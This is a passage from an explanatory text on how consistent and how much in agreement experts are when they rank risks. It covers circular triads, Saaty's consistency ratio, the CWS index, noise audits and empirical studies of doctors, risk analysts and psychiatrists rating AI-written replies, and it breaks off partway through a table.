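Ashton (2000) reviewed test-retest studies of professionals making judgements like those in their everyday work. Most of the research was in medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management, and business. Some studies repeated cases within a single session, and others repeated the task a few days to several months later. Average reliability differed between areas and between the two designs, so a figure from one field or design is a poor guide to another. The studies also varied widely in quality, and Ashton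 concluded that knowledge of the subject was "quite meager".

*Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012), a later comparison of seven fields, found that experts in every field agreed with themselves more than with one another, as the town's experts do. Wine judges agreed less than the other professionals, both with themselves and with one another, although individuals in every field varied greatly.

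When the software professionals estimated the same task twice, the larger estimate was on average 71% higher than the smaller one, and the median difference was 50%. One professional estimated a task at 80 hours in one session and 30 in another. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, so they could still tell large tasks from small ones. Adding up each person's estimates for all six repeated tasks reduced the median inconsistency from 50% to 36%, because some errors cancelled out.

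Abercrombie and colleagues studied annotators, who label texts used to train and test language software. They asked online workers to label 200 short texts, 50 for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive. Two weeks later, the 16 who completed the study labelled the same texts again and changed their answers on more than 25% of items. All were inconsistent to a similar degree, repeating between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels.

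These figures probably overstate how often annotators change their minds about ordinary texts, because the researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. But each task offered only two or three labels, so people would often have repeated a label by chance. For offensive messages, the annotators repeated 74% of their labels. If they had used the two labels equally often, random answers would have matched 50% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.49.

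Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would show why people disagree. If annotators disagree with one another but stick to their own answers, they may have different but stable points of view. If they also contradict themselves, the text may be ambiguous or they may have worked carelessly. To test this, two researchers labelled each text as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but the labels did not explain the pattern of agreement. The test was weak, however, because the two researchers often disagreed on the labels, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

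### Circular answers in pairwise comparisons

A planner who has only one meeting with the experts can still check whether an expert's answers contradict one another. In pairwise comparisons, the simplest contradiction is a circle of three hazards, or circular triad, like those in the wiring experts' answers. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith built a coefficient from the number of these triads, which Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, explains and extends. If *d* is the number of circular triads and *d*max is the largest number possible, then

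ζ = 1 − *d*/*d*max

For *n* hazards, the largest possible number of circles, *d*max, is (*n*³ − *n*)/24 if *n* is odd and (*n*³ − 4*n*)/24 if *n* is even. The coefficient is 1 when there are no circles and 0 when there are *d*max.

The planner doesn't have to search for the circles. If *w* is the number of comparisons in which a hazard came out as the worse of the two, then

*d* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ*w*(*w* − 1)/2

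The first term counts all the possible sets of three hazards, and the sum counts the sets that the expert ordered consistently. Each consistent set has exactly one hazard that the expert judged worse than both of the others.

Suppose expert A compares all ten pairs of the town's hazards. Nine answers follow A's original list (flood, fire, epidemic, cyberattack, power failure), but in the tenth A says that a power failure is worse than an epidemic. Flood is the worse hazard in four comparisons, fire in three, and each of the others in one. Five hazards make 10 groups of three, and the sum is 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 9, which leaves one circular triad: epidemic over cyberattack, cyberattack over power failure, and power failure over epidemic. Five hazards can produce at most five circular triads, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

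A coefficient of 0.8 is weak evidence of consistency with so few hazards. Someone who answered all ten questions by tossing a coin would average 2.5 circles, for a coefficient of 0.5, and would score 0.8 or higher 23% of the time. Longer lists make guessing easier to detect. With the 15 environments that the wiring experts compared, up to 140 circles are possible, and random answers would produce about 114, for a coefficient of 0.19. The usual statistical test relies on an approximation that may be wrong with fewer than eight items, according to R Documentation's *circular*, a page about software for the test.

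The number of circles also depends on which answer is reversed. If A had instead said that a power failure was worse than a flood, reversing the top and bottom of the list, that one answer would have produced three circles, giving a coefficient of 0.4. Reversing two neighbours creates no circles, because the answers still fit a complete ranking. The town's experts changed their answers between occasions only in this way, so each could have scored a perfect 1 on both days, and the planner would have discovered the inconsistency only by asking twice.

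Allowing experts to call two hazards equally serious complicates the count of inconsistent triads. Kułakowski shows that four items can produce at most two inconsistent triads without ties and at most four with ties. One of the new types arises when an expert calls flood and fire equal, and fire and epidemic equal, but flood worse than epidemic. Kułakowski counts this as inconsistent, but it may be reasonable if "equal" only means too close to distinguish, since two small differences can add up to a noticeable one.

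### Saaty's consistency ratio

Some methods also have experts judge how many times worse one hazard is than another. The best known is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. If flood is twice as serious as fire, and fire is twice as serious as an epidemic, then flood should be four times as serious as an epidemic. Kułakowski's *Cardinal and Ordinal Inconsistency in the Pairwise Comparisons Matrix* gives the general rule that the product of the first two ratios should equal the third.

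Saaty arranged the ratios in a square table and calculated its largest eigenvalue, λmax, a number that equals *n* if all the ratios fit together and exceeds *n* if they do not. The consistency index is

CI = (λmax − *n*)/(*n* − 1)

The consistency ratio divides this index by the average index for tables filled in at random, which Saaty put at 0.58 for three items. A ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and analysts conventionally accept ratios up to 0.1.

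If the expert says a flood is eight times as serious as an epidemic, instead of four times, λmax is 3.054, the index is 0.027 and the ratio is 0.05. The answers pass, even though one of them is twice what the others imply. If the expert instead says an epidemic is twice as serious as a flood, the answers are circular. λmax is then 3.5 and the ratio is 0.25/0.58 = 0.43, which is far too high.

Unlike Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient, which uses only the order within each pair, Saaty's ratio depends on the size of a contradiction. Suppose an expert rates flood 1.2 times as serious as fire, fire 1.2 times as serious as epidemic, and epidemic 1.2 times as serious as flood. Saaty's ratio is 0.03, but Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient is 0, the worst possible score. Saaty's ratio is more informative for a council dividing its budget, because the expert rates the three hazards as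 nearly equal. An analyst can also run the triad test on the same answers by ignoring the size of the ratios, as Iida proposes.

### Checking a ranking against the expert's own reasons

Another check compares an expert's direct ranking with one calculated from what the expert says matters. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have used this approach with risk panels. Suppose expert A says that deaths should count for 70% of a hazard's seriousness and disruption for 30%, and scores each hazard from 0 to 10 on both.

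| Hazard | Deaths | Disruption | Weighted score | Calculated rank | A's direct rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Fire | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Epidemic | 9 | 6 | 8.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 7 | 2.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Power failure | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 4 | 5 |

Σ*d*² is 8, so rho between the two rankings is 0.6. The largest difference is for epidemic, which comes first by A's own weights but third in A's direct ranking. A may have lost track of some considerations when ranking all five hazards at once. Or A may have thought a serious epidemic was unlikely, and neither deaths nor disruption covers likelihood. If so, the direct ranking is better and the list of attributes is incomplete. The planner should therefore ask A about the difference before correcting either ranking.

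An analyst can also infer the weights from a series of judgements. In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time*, 33 students rated the acceptability of 50 imaginary power and water plants, described how they had decided, and did both again two weeks later. The researchers compared the repeatability of the ratings, of predictions from a statistical model of each student's ratings, and of predictions from each student's description. On average, all three repeated better than chance. A model applies its weights consistently, but its predictions can still change between sessions if the student's ratings or description change.

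### Consistency and expertise

An expert who gives every hazard a score of 5 is consistent, but the scores are useless to the planner. Grimstad and Jørgensen make the same point about someone who always estimates that a task will take 10 hours.

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index deals with the expert who gives everything the same score. The idea is that an expert should give different answers to different cases and similar answers to the same case. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, define the index as

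CWS = discrimination/inconsistency

For numerical scores, discrimination is the variance of the cases' average scores multiplied by the number of times the expert scored each case. Inconsistency is the variance between repeated scores of the same case, averaged over the cases. Two more invented experts, D and E, score the town's hazards from 0 to 10 on two occasions:

| Expert | Occasion | Flood | Fire | Epidemic | Cyberattack | Power failure |
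|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | First | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| D | Second | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| E | First | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| E | Second | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

D and E each changed four scores by one point, so each has an inconsistency of 0.4. D's discrimination is 12.1 and E's is 0.4, which gives D a CWS of about 30 and E a CWS of 1. Random scores would also give a CWS of around 1, so E's answers provide no evidence that E can tell the hazards apart. The expert who always answers 5 has no CWS, because both parts of the fraction are zero.

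For complete rankings, the CWS index adds nothing to rho, because an expert cannot put every hazard in the same place, and pairs of rankings with the same rho always have the same CWS. The CWS is 23.75 for each of A, B and C. The index is useful when experts give scores, as the government departments behind the British risk register do.

Weiss and colleagues tested the index on two tasks with known right answers. Twenty students did difficult sums in their heads, and twelve experienced golfers putted balls towards a target. The rank correlation (rho) between CWS and accuracy was 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The golf result is good given that the researchers calculated CWS only from how far each ball rolled, without using the position of the target. But ranking participants by how close they came to the group's average answers matched accuracy better on both tasks, with a rho of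 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the average is a good substitute for the right answer when people do a task reasonably well. An organiser can seldom assume that people judge rare hazards that well.

They also describe a high CWS as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. An expert who scored hazards only by how often they appeared in newspapers could distinguish between them clearly and consistently, and so get an excellent CWS. The index also requires all the experts to judge the same cases under the same conditions, and some judgements can't meaningfully be repeated.

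The results for experts are mixed. Weiss and colleagues cite a study in which ergonomists scored higher than members of other professions when judging patients' risk of arm and hand disorders. But *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, found no significant difference in CWS scores between qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risk in various flying conditions. Flight experience also made no difference to the scores. The scores alone cannot show whether the index failed to detect the pilots' expertise or flying had not made them better at this kind of rating.

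Grimstad and Jørgensen had records of how accurately their seven software professionals had estimated earlier tasks. CWS was no better at identifying the accurate estimators than inconsistency alone, and neither worked well. The person with the lowest median inconsistency, 11%, had a median error of 81% on the earlier tasks. When this person was excluded, the more consistent estimators tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.4), but with so few people even that could easily be due to chance.

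## How much of the disagreement between experts is each expert's own inconsistency?

A's and B's first rankings of the town's hazards correlated at 0.8. But A's first and second rankings correlated at only 0.9, so some of the disagreement between A and B may come from the same day-to-day variation that made A's two rankings differ. The planner can estimate how much by treating each answer as a sum of several parts and measuring how much each part varies.

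### The parts of a score

Suppose several experts score several risks on more than one occasion. The score that expert *j* gives risk *i* on occasion *k* is

*x*ᵢⱼₖ = μ + *r*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ + *s*ᵢⱼ + *o*ᵢⱼₖ

| Part | Meaning | Name for its spread |
|---|---|---|
| μ | The average of all the scores | None |
| *r*ᵢ | How far risk *i* lies above or below that average | Differences between the risks, which the panel is there to find |
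| *e*ⱼ | How much higher or lower expert *j* scores in general | Level noise |
| *s*ᵢⱼ | How much higher or lower expert *j* always scores risk *i* in particular | Stable pattern noise |
| *o*ᵢⱼₖ | Whatever is left over on that occasion | Occasion noise |

Another invented expert, F, is on a panel whose average score across all risks is 5 out of 10. The average for flood is 2 points higher. F generally scores risks 1 point higher than the other experts do, but always takes 1.5 points off floods because F trusts the town's flood wall. On the day of the survey, F has just driven through a storm and adds half a point. F's score for flood is 5 + 2 + 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 7.

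The names for the three kinds of noise come from a 2021 book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on radiation oncology, applies them to doctors who outline tumours before treatment. One doctor may consistently draw larger outlines than another (level noise), doctors may respond differently to particular types of tumour (pattern noise), and the same doctor may draw a different outline when tired than when rested (occasion noise).

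The underlying statistics are older and come from educational testing. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from an American educational-measurement body, contrasts the classical view of a score as a true value plus one error with a model that has several errors. In its example, two raters mark 100 people's answers to four writing prompts, and the variation in marks splits into seven components. A planner who treated the occasion as a separate factor would also get seven components, including one for shifts that all the experts share, such as the town's three experts all moving epidemic up a place on the second occasion. The simpler model above includes such shifts in the occasion part, as if each expert had changed independently.

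If the parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

System noise is the total spread of different experts' scores for the same risk. Suppose level noise is 1 point, stable pattern noise is 2 and occasion noise is 2. System noise is then √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 points. Occasion noise accounts for 44% of the square of system noise, but making every expert perfectly consistent would only reduce system noise to √(1 + 4), or about 2.2 points.

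The 44% can be calculated more quickly from the differences between scores. Two experts' scores for a risk differ because of all three kinds of noise, but one expert's two scores for it differ only because of occasion noise. The share of disagreement that comes from the experts' own inconsistency is therefore the average squared difference within experts divided by the average squared difference between them. In the example, this is (2 × 4)/(2 × 9), or 44%.

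The same calculation works for the town's rankings. Each expert's two lists have a Σ*d*² of 2. Between experts, Σ*d*² was 4, 32 and 32 on the first occasion and 10, 38 and 32 on the second, an average of 24.7. Inconsistency therefore accounts for 2/24.7, or about 8%, of the disagreement. For A and B alone, the average is 7 and the share is 29%. Asking everybody to take more care might bring A and B noticeably closer, but it would do very little to reduce their disagreement with C.

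### Running a noise audit

A noise audit measures these quantities in a working organisation. Kahneman described the basic version to Nesterak, and the fifth step below extends it to isolate occasion noise.

1. The organiser picks people whose judgements are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the underwriters who set premiums at one insurance company.
2. The organiser writes realistic cases, of the sort these people meet at work, and gives everyone the same information.
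3. Each person judges every case alone and answers with a precise number, such as a premium in dollars.
4. Before anyone sees the results, managers say how much variation they expect.
5. Some weeks later, the same people judge the same cases again, preferably without recognising them.
6. The organiser calculates the three kinds of noise.

In the last step, the organiser calculates level noise as the standard deviation of the experts' average scores. System noise² is the variance between experts on each risk, averaged over the risks. Occasion noise² is half the average squared difference between an expert's first and second scores. Subtracting level noise² and occasion noise² from system noise² leaves stable pattern noise². With only a few risks, some pattern and occasion noise remains in each expert's average and inflates the level noise, so the organiser should use an analysis of variance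 that corrects for this.

At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference between underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%. If that is measured relative to the average of the two premiums, one underwriter would ask $7,250 and another $12,750. Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations* gives 43% for claims adjusters assessing identical claims. Differences between colleagues contain all three kinds of noise, so the company would need the same underwriters to price the same policies more than once to find out whether they disagreed with one another or were each inconsistent.

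An audit with one rating per expert cannot separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. The terms *s*ᵢⱼ and *o*ᵢⱼₖ then appear in the formula only as a sum, so any way of splitting that sum fits the data equally well. In the town, the only evidence that C's view is settled comes from C's second list, which also put cyberattack first.

Published audits sometimes blur these distinctions. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) examined the labels that people give to test questions for AI systems. They acknowledge that occasion noise is hard to isolate in their data because each person labeled a question at most once. Their first formula for pattern noise takes the standard deviation of the questions' average labels, which measures how much the questions differ. As they point out, it gives 0.49 even when everyone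 agrees on which 60 of 100 sentences are plausible. Their replacement calculates the standard deviation of the labels on each question, then takes the standard deviation of those values. That gives 0 under perfect agreement, but it would also give 0 if people split evenly on every question.

*Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 medical studies. Its table of definitions correctly describes pattern noise as an interaction between the judge and the case, but its text equates pattern noise with one doctor's consistency over time. Under the definition in the text, C's lasting concern about cyberattacks would count as inconsistency.

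### Noise in rankings

When every expert ranks all of the same risks, each expert's ranks have the same sum, so the expert effect *e*ⱼ is zero for everyone and there is no level noise. Their disagreement then consists only of stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

Ranking can also remove disagreement that comes only from how people use a scale, such as when some experts spread their scores more widely than others. D and E, the two invented experts who scored the town's hazards twice, had similar overall averages of 5.6 and 5.2, but on average D scored flood 3 points higher than E and power failure 2 points lower. Under the model, these gaps count as stable pattern noise, even though both experts put power failure last. Mishra's review of the book quotes its warning that people may differ "not because they disagree but because they scale differently".

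### Correcting agreement for inconsistency

Occasion noise, the day-to-day variation in an expert's own answers, makes experts look further apart than their lasting views are. A correlation measures how much two experts' answers vary together, relative to how much each expert's answers vary. If the experts' day-to-day changes are unrelated, they increase the variation in each expert's answers without increasing how much the answers vary together, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

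The usual correction, devised by Charles Spearman, whose name is also on rho, reverses this effect. An expert's correlation with themselves, *r*AA, estimates the share of variance in their answers that is stable. The correlation between the stable parts of A's and B's answers is then

*r*corrected = *r*AB/√(*r*AA × *r*BB)

All three of the town's experts have a self-correlation of 0.9. Correcting for this inconsistency raises the correlation between A and B from 0.8 to 0.8/√(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.89 and changes C's correlation with each of them from −0.6 to −0.67. C disagrees more with A and B after the correction, so C's dissent is not occasion noise.

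An example with five hazards can only illustrate the method. With the second occasion's lists, the corrected correlation is 0.56 between A and B and −1, a perfect reversal, between A and C. The formula can even give a correlation above the maximum of 1. If A and B had correlated at 0.95, the corrected value would have been 1.06. The formula also assumes that the experts' changes are unrelated, which is doubtful when all three have just moved the same hazard up their lists.

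With more data, the correction helps a planner judge how much agreement to reasonably expect. The software professionals who estimated tasks twice had a correlation of 0.7 between their first and second estimates. So even if two of them had identical lasting views, their estimates would correlate at only about 0.7.

A similar formula comes from social judgment theory, which studies how people combine several uncertain clues into one judgement. As Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, explain, researchers fit a regression to each person's judgements to find the weights that the person gives to the clues. The agreement between two people is then roughly

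*r* ≈ *G* × *R*₁ × *R*₂

where *G* is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions and each *R* is the correlation between a person's actual judgements and their own regression. In a 1976 study, 16 insurance managers judged 200 applicants' files, and *R* ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Two managers who weighed everything identically would have correlated at 0.49 if both were at the top of that range and at 0.20 if both were at the bottom. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of inconsistency, because a manager who faithfully applied a rule too complicated for the regression would also get a low *R*.

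People seldom recognise inconsistency as a source of disagreement. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer, whom Doherty and colleagues quote, argued in 1976 that when people cannot find a system in an opponent's judgements, they look for hidden motives. Doherty and colleagues also describe a re-enactment of negotiations over a three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971. Three negotiators from each side rated 25 possible contracts. They had known one another for years and were sure they understood their counterparts' priorities, but they did not. The weights they said they gave the issues also didn't closely match their own ratings.

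### Why some risks produce more reversals

Inconsistency depends on the case as well as the expert. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) starts from a simple model of a yes-or-no judgement, in which an expert draws a few clues from the available evidence and goes with the majority. When the expert judges the case again, they draw a new set of clues, which may favour the other answer.

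If a share *P* of experts is right about a case, and all experts draw clues in the same way, each expert has a chance *P* of being right on each occasion. The expert can reverse by being right and then wrong, with probability *P*(1 − *P*), or by being wrong and then right, with the same probability. The chance of a reversal is therefore

*I* = 2*P*(1 − *P*)

Two randomly chosen experts disagree 50% of the time when experts are evenly split, and 18% of the time when 90% of them give the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

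Experts who agree on a wrong answer are also consistent, because most of the clues they draw point to that answer. Suppose an expert judges each case twice, drawing five new clues each time and going with the majority. If each clue has a 90% chance of pointing to the right answer, the expert is right 99% of the time and reverses in fewer than 2% of cases. If each clue instead has a 90% chance of pointing to the *wrong* answer, the expert is wrong 99% of the time and reverses just as rarely. Litvinova and colleagues call cases "kind" when the evidence tends to point the right way and "wicked" when it tends to mislead. An expert's consistency shows how clearly the evidence points to one answer, so it is a sign of accuracy only if most cases are kind.

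Litvinova and colleagues tested the model on two existing sets of medical diagnoses. In the first, 102 radiologists each judged 46 or 58 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and changed a median of 21% of their diagnoses. In the second, 13 physicians judged 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and changed 13%. In both, doctors were more likely to change their diagnosis when their colleagues disagreed about the case, even though they didn't know what their colleagues had said. The rate of changed diagnoses also varied more between cases than between doctors.

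The mammogram results clearly showed the predicted pattern for both kind and wicked cases. The spine results were less conclusive for wicked cases, of which there were fewer. All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so every wrong answer was a false alarm. The study therefore does not show whether radiologists who miss the same tumour would miss it again on a second reading.

The doctors were also less confident about cases that divided their colleagues, and they were more likely to change diagnoses they were less confident in. When a doctor gave two conflicting diagnoses, picking the more confident one worked better than picking at random. But on wicked cases it was no better than keeping the first diagnosis, so a planner should take C's or A's confidence as proof only that the evidence looked clear to that expert.

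The formula 2*P*(1 − *P*) also gives the chance that two different experts, picked at random from a large group, disagree about a case. In the model, experts therefore contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, and all disagreement comes from each expert's own inconsistency. This is because the model assumes that all experts are alike, which Litvinova and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. If half the experts always say yes and the other half always say no, *P* is 0.5 but nobody ever reverses. Lasting differences between experts push the average rate of reversals below 2*P*(1 − *P*), and larger differences push it further below.

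Dlugos and colleagues summarise an older study in which surgeons gave their opinions on 19 test cases and gave them again later. Their summary groups the results into bands. For example, surgeons reversed 20–29% of their answers in eight cases, and 60–69% of surgeons agreed in six cases. If the question was simply whether to operate, taking the middle of each band gives an average reversal rate of about 23%, while two different surgeons would have disagreed about 32% of the time. The surgeons' own inconsistency would then account for roughly 70% of the disagreement. Because the bands are wide, the true share could be anywhere from half to nearly all, but even half is far more than the 8% in the town.

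This is hard to reconcile with the common generalisation that occasion noise, an expert's own inconsistency from one occasion to the next, is the smallest of the three kinds of noise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively rank it smallest in most settings, and National Academies slides on criminal sentencing describe judges' personal responses to particular crimes and defendants as the biggest kind. But Brehmer thought that inconsistency was what prevented people from reaching stable agreement. Both may be right about different tasks. Surgeons with similar training facing borderline patients have little to disagree about except where to draw the line, whereas judges may hold firm and conflicting views about what a crime deserves.

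Research outside medicine also links reversals to choices between options of similar value. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people choosing between two gambles of similar average value reversed about 25% of their choices when they faced the same pair again. They rarely chose the worse gamble when one was plainly better. The paper also reviews evidence that each of a person's answers tends to resemble the last, whereas the usual models treat occasion noise as independent each time. If experts behave the same way, an audit that repeats its questions within an hour will find less occasion noise than one that waits a month.

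### Whether all of it deserves to be called noise

Doherty and colleagues object to the term "stable pattern noise". Researchers in their field call the consistent part of a person's judgements a policy, which reflects the person's goals, values, training and experience. They argue that differences in policy are often honest differences of opinion, and that people should examine them before trying to eliminate them.

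One of their examples is the US agency that fines trucking companies for safety violations, which found that fines for the same violation could differ by region and investigator. In 2005, facilitators had investigators from across the country set fines for the same cases, much as in a noise audit. The facilitators then calculated how much weight each investigator gave to factors such as culpability and previous violations. The investigators had not known how much they disagreed, or that they weighed the factors differently. If they had seen only a figure for total noise, they would have known they had a problem but not what to discuss. With the weights available, they discussed them, tested several versions and settled on a shared formula.

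In an emailed reply, Kahneman (2022) largely accepted the point, agreeing that what the book calls pattern noise is part of what his critics call policy. He said professionals should make the distinction, but that it had not been possible to cover it in a book for general readers. He defended the word "noise" for the situation the book addresses, in which individuals speak for an organisation that is expected to have a single voice. The trucking investigators' differences fit both descriptions, since they were honest opinions but also unfair to companies that happened to get a strict investigator.

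*Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's review of the book, objects instead that if noise is whatever obscures a signal, there has to be a signal. The book acknowledges that its error equation does not apply to judgements without a true value. In a risk ranking, the objection applies mainly to disagreements about values, not facts.

Whether C's dissent is noise therefore depends partly on why C is on the panel. Kahneman told Nesterak that when team members have different expertise and each makes a partial judgement, they should not all give the same answers. If the planner invited C for knowledge of the power grid, C's lasting difference from A and B may be what the town needs. But if all three were supposed to apply the same published criteria to the same evidence, the planner has reason to ask why C's results are so different.

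Even occasion noise can be informative. Sundh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* that whether variability is unwanted has little to do with whether anyone can learn from it. For example, C's swap of flood and epidemic suggests that C sees little difference between the two hazards, so the planner could treat them as tied on C's list.

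## How much do expert risk rankings vary in practice?

The town's experts are fictional, but researchers have measured the same kinds of variation among real experts on hospital errors, invasive species, air accidents, factory hazards and advice from AI systems. Agreement was usually weak, even among people with similar training who used the same scale. Agreement was stronger among risk managers who worked from the same fact sheets.

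### Listing the risks

Expert rankings can diverge before any scoring begins, because experts may not think of the same risks. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two teams from different teaching hospitals under the same English hospital trust. In 2009, the teams separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team maps a process, lists what could go wrong at each step and scores each possible failure.

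Both teams broke the process into five similar steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures were on both lists. The published overlap is 17%, which is 17 divided by the 100 entries on the two lists. But each shared failure takes up two of those entries, so a clearer figure is 34% of each list, or 20% of the 83 different failures the teams found between them.

The teams' scores and priorities also differed markedly. In FMEA, a team multiplies scores for severity, probability and detectability, each usually from 1 to 10, to get a "risk priority number". Multiplying magnifies small disagreements. If one team gives a failure 5 on all three scales and the other gives it 6, the results are 125 and 216. The effect of one extra point also depends on the other two scores. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, one failure scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability,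 and another scores 8, 3 and 8. Both come to 192, but one more point for severity raises the first to 256 and the second to 216.

Both teams overlooked at least one type of problem, missed doses. The trust's incident database for 2006 to 2009 contained 22 relevant incidents with the two drugs. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed, but seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. The database is incomplete because hospital staff don't report every error, but checking the lists against it revealed an omission that comparing them with each other could not.

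Because each team produced only one result, the cause of the disagreement is hard to identify. The teams came from different hospitals, and only 14 of the 70 people invited took part, so a few strong personalities could have shaped either list. A second team at each hospital would have shown whether teams at the same hospital differed just as much.

### Scoring the same list

Expert rankings can vary for many reasons even when all the experts are given the same list. González-Moreno, Lazzaro and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency of impact assessment protocols for non-native species*, had 89 specialists assess the harm that 57 plants, animals and pathogens could do in Europe. They used 11 protocols, which are questionnaires with rules for turning the answers into a score. Some protocols cover only certain kinds of species. Between five and eight specialists assessed each species, for a total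 of 2,614 assessments.

The researchers converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured disagreement by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient averaged 40%, which for a species with a mean score of 0.5 is a standard deviation of 0.2, or slightly less than one step on a five-level scale. The specialists agreed completely in 10% of the combinations of species and protocol, but the highest coefficient was 223%.

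That maximum may overstate the disagreement. The formula gives 223% whenever four out of five assessors choose the lowest possible score, zero, and the fifth chooses anything else, even the next level up (0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.25 on a five-level scale). Scores of 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1 are just as far apart, but their coefficient is 14% because their mean is higher. The coefficient of variation therefore exaggerates disagreement about harmless species relative to harmful ones.

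Protocols with three levels produced less variation than those with five or more, but they leave many species tied. González-Moreno and colleagues recommend five levels as a compromise. Protocols that score a species by its worst impact also produced less variation, though this may be partly an effect of the formula, since taking the worst impact raises the mean.

The choice of protocol also changed which species ranked worst. Six protocols applied to every group of species, and the correlations between their rankings averaged 0.55, with a low of 0.16. The six fell into two groups, according to whether they counted social and economic harm or only environmental harm. A crop pest may do a lot of economic damage and very little to wild ecosystems, so the two kinds of ranking can differ and both be right.

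The specialists also chose their own reading for each species, so some of the variation between them may come from having read different evidence. Giving them all the same papers would, in principle, have reduced that source of variation.

Experts can also disagree about events that have already happened. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers gave 10 accident investigators 12 real events at a large European airline. For each event, the investigators judged the worst outcome that could have followed, the most credible outcome and the level of risk. Agreement was low to moderate. Two investigators may give different risk levels simply because one is imagining a crash and the other a damaged wing, so it is useful to ask about outcomes separately.

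In a companion study at the airline, the researchers used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and found that only four could be reliably used as experts. Karanikas and Kaspers do not blame the staff's skills, but they urge organisations to stop equating experience with expertise and to train people in making expert judgements.

### Likelihood and severity

Many risk scores combine a judgement of how bad an event would be with one of how likely it is. In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo examined these two judgements separately. They asked 44 safety analysts to assess six hazards in an airbag factory, including noise, tripping and being hit by a fork-lift truck. All the analysts saw the same descriptions, pictures and videos, so differences in information can't explain much of their disagreement. Each analyst used four versions of a risk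 matrix, all of which gave each hazard one of five priority levels.

For these priority levels, Krippendorff's alpha between analysts ranged from 0 (no better than chance) to 0.3. The analysts agreed more about severity, with alphas of 0.25 to 0.5, and slightly less about likelihood and the other ingredients. Carvalho and Melo suggest that clear descriptions of the severity levels helped. Another possible reason is that a video can show what a fork-lift truck could do to someone, but not how often that happens.

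Analysts with more practical experience or more expertise in using risk matrices agreed with each other no more than the rest did. In the species study, scores were slightly closer when the assessors knew the species well, but the amount of published research on a species had no detectable effect. An organiser therefore has little reason to expect that a more senior panel will agree.

Scoring severity and likelihood separately is worthwhile only if experts can tell them apart. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of potential harm. These two scores correlated at 0.914, and Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on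 an overall impression of risk.

The scales probably contributed to the correlation. On severity, a 5 meant that the reply would cause no foreseeable harm, and on likelihood, a 5 meant that it either contained nothing harmful or clearly discouraged harmful action. A harmless reply would therefore get a 5 on both, even from a psychiatrist who carefully distinguished severity from likelihood. Whatever the cause, multiplying two such similar scores comes close to squaring one of them.

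### Three psychiatrists with different standards

The psychiatrists had more guidance than most risk panels get. Every level of each scale had a written description, and they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on other examples. They still agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's scores of 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors. Their scores were furthest apart for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, which averaged about 0.60 points from the panel's mean, and closest for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which averaged about 0.46. The difference between these averages is small on a five-point scale.

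Over all eight factors, the psychiatrists' average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. This looks like level noise, with one lenient psychiatrist and two stricter ones. The averages for individual factors show something more complicated:

| Factor | Psychiatrist 1 | Psychiatrist 2 | Psychiatrist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
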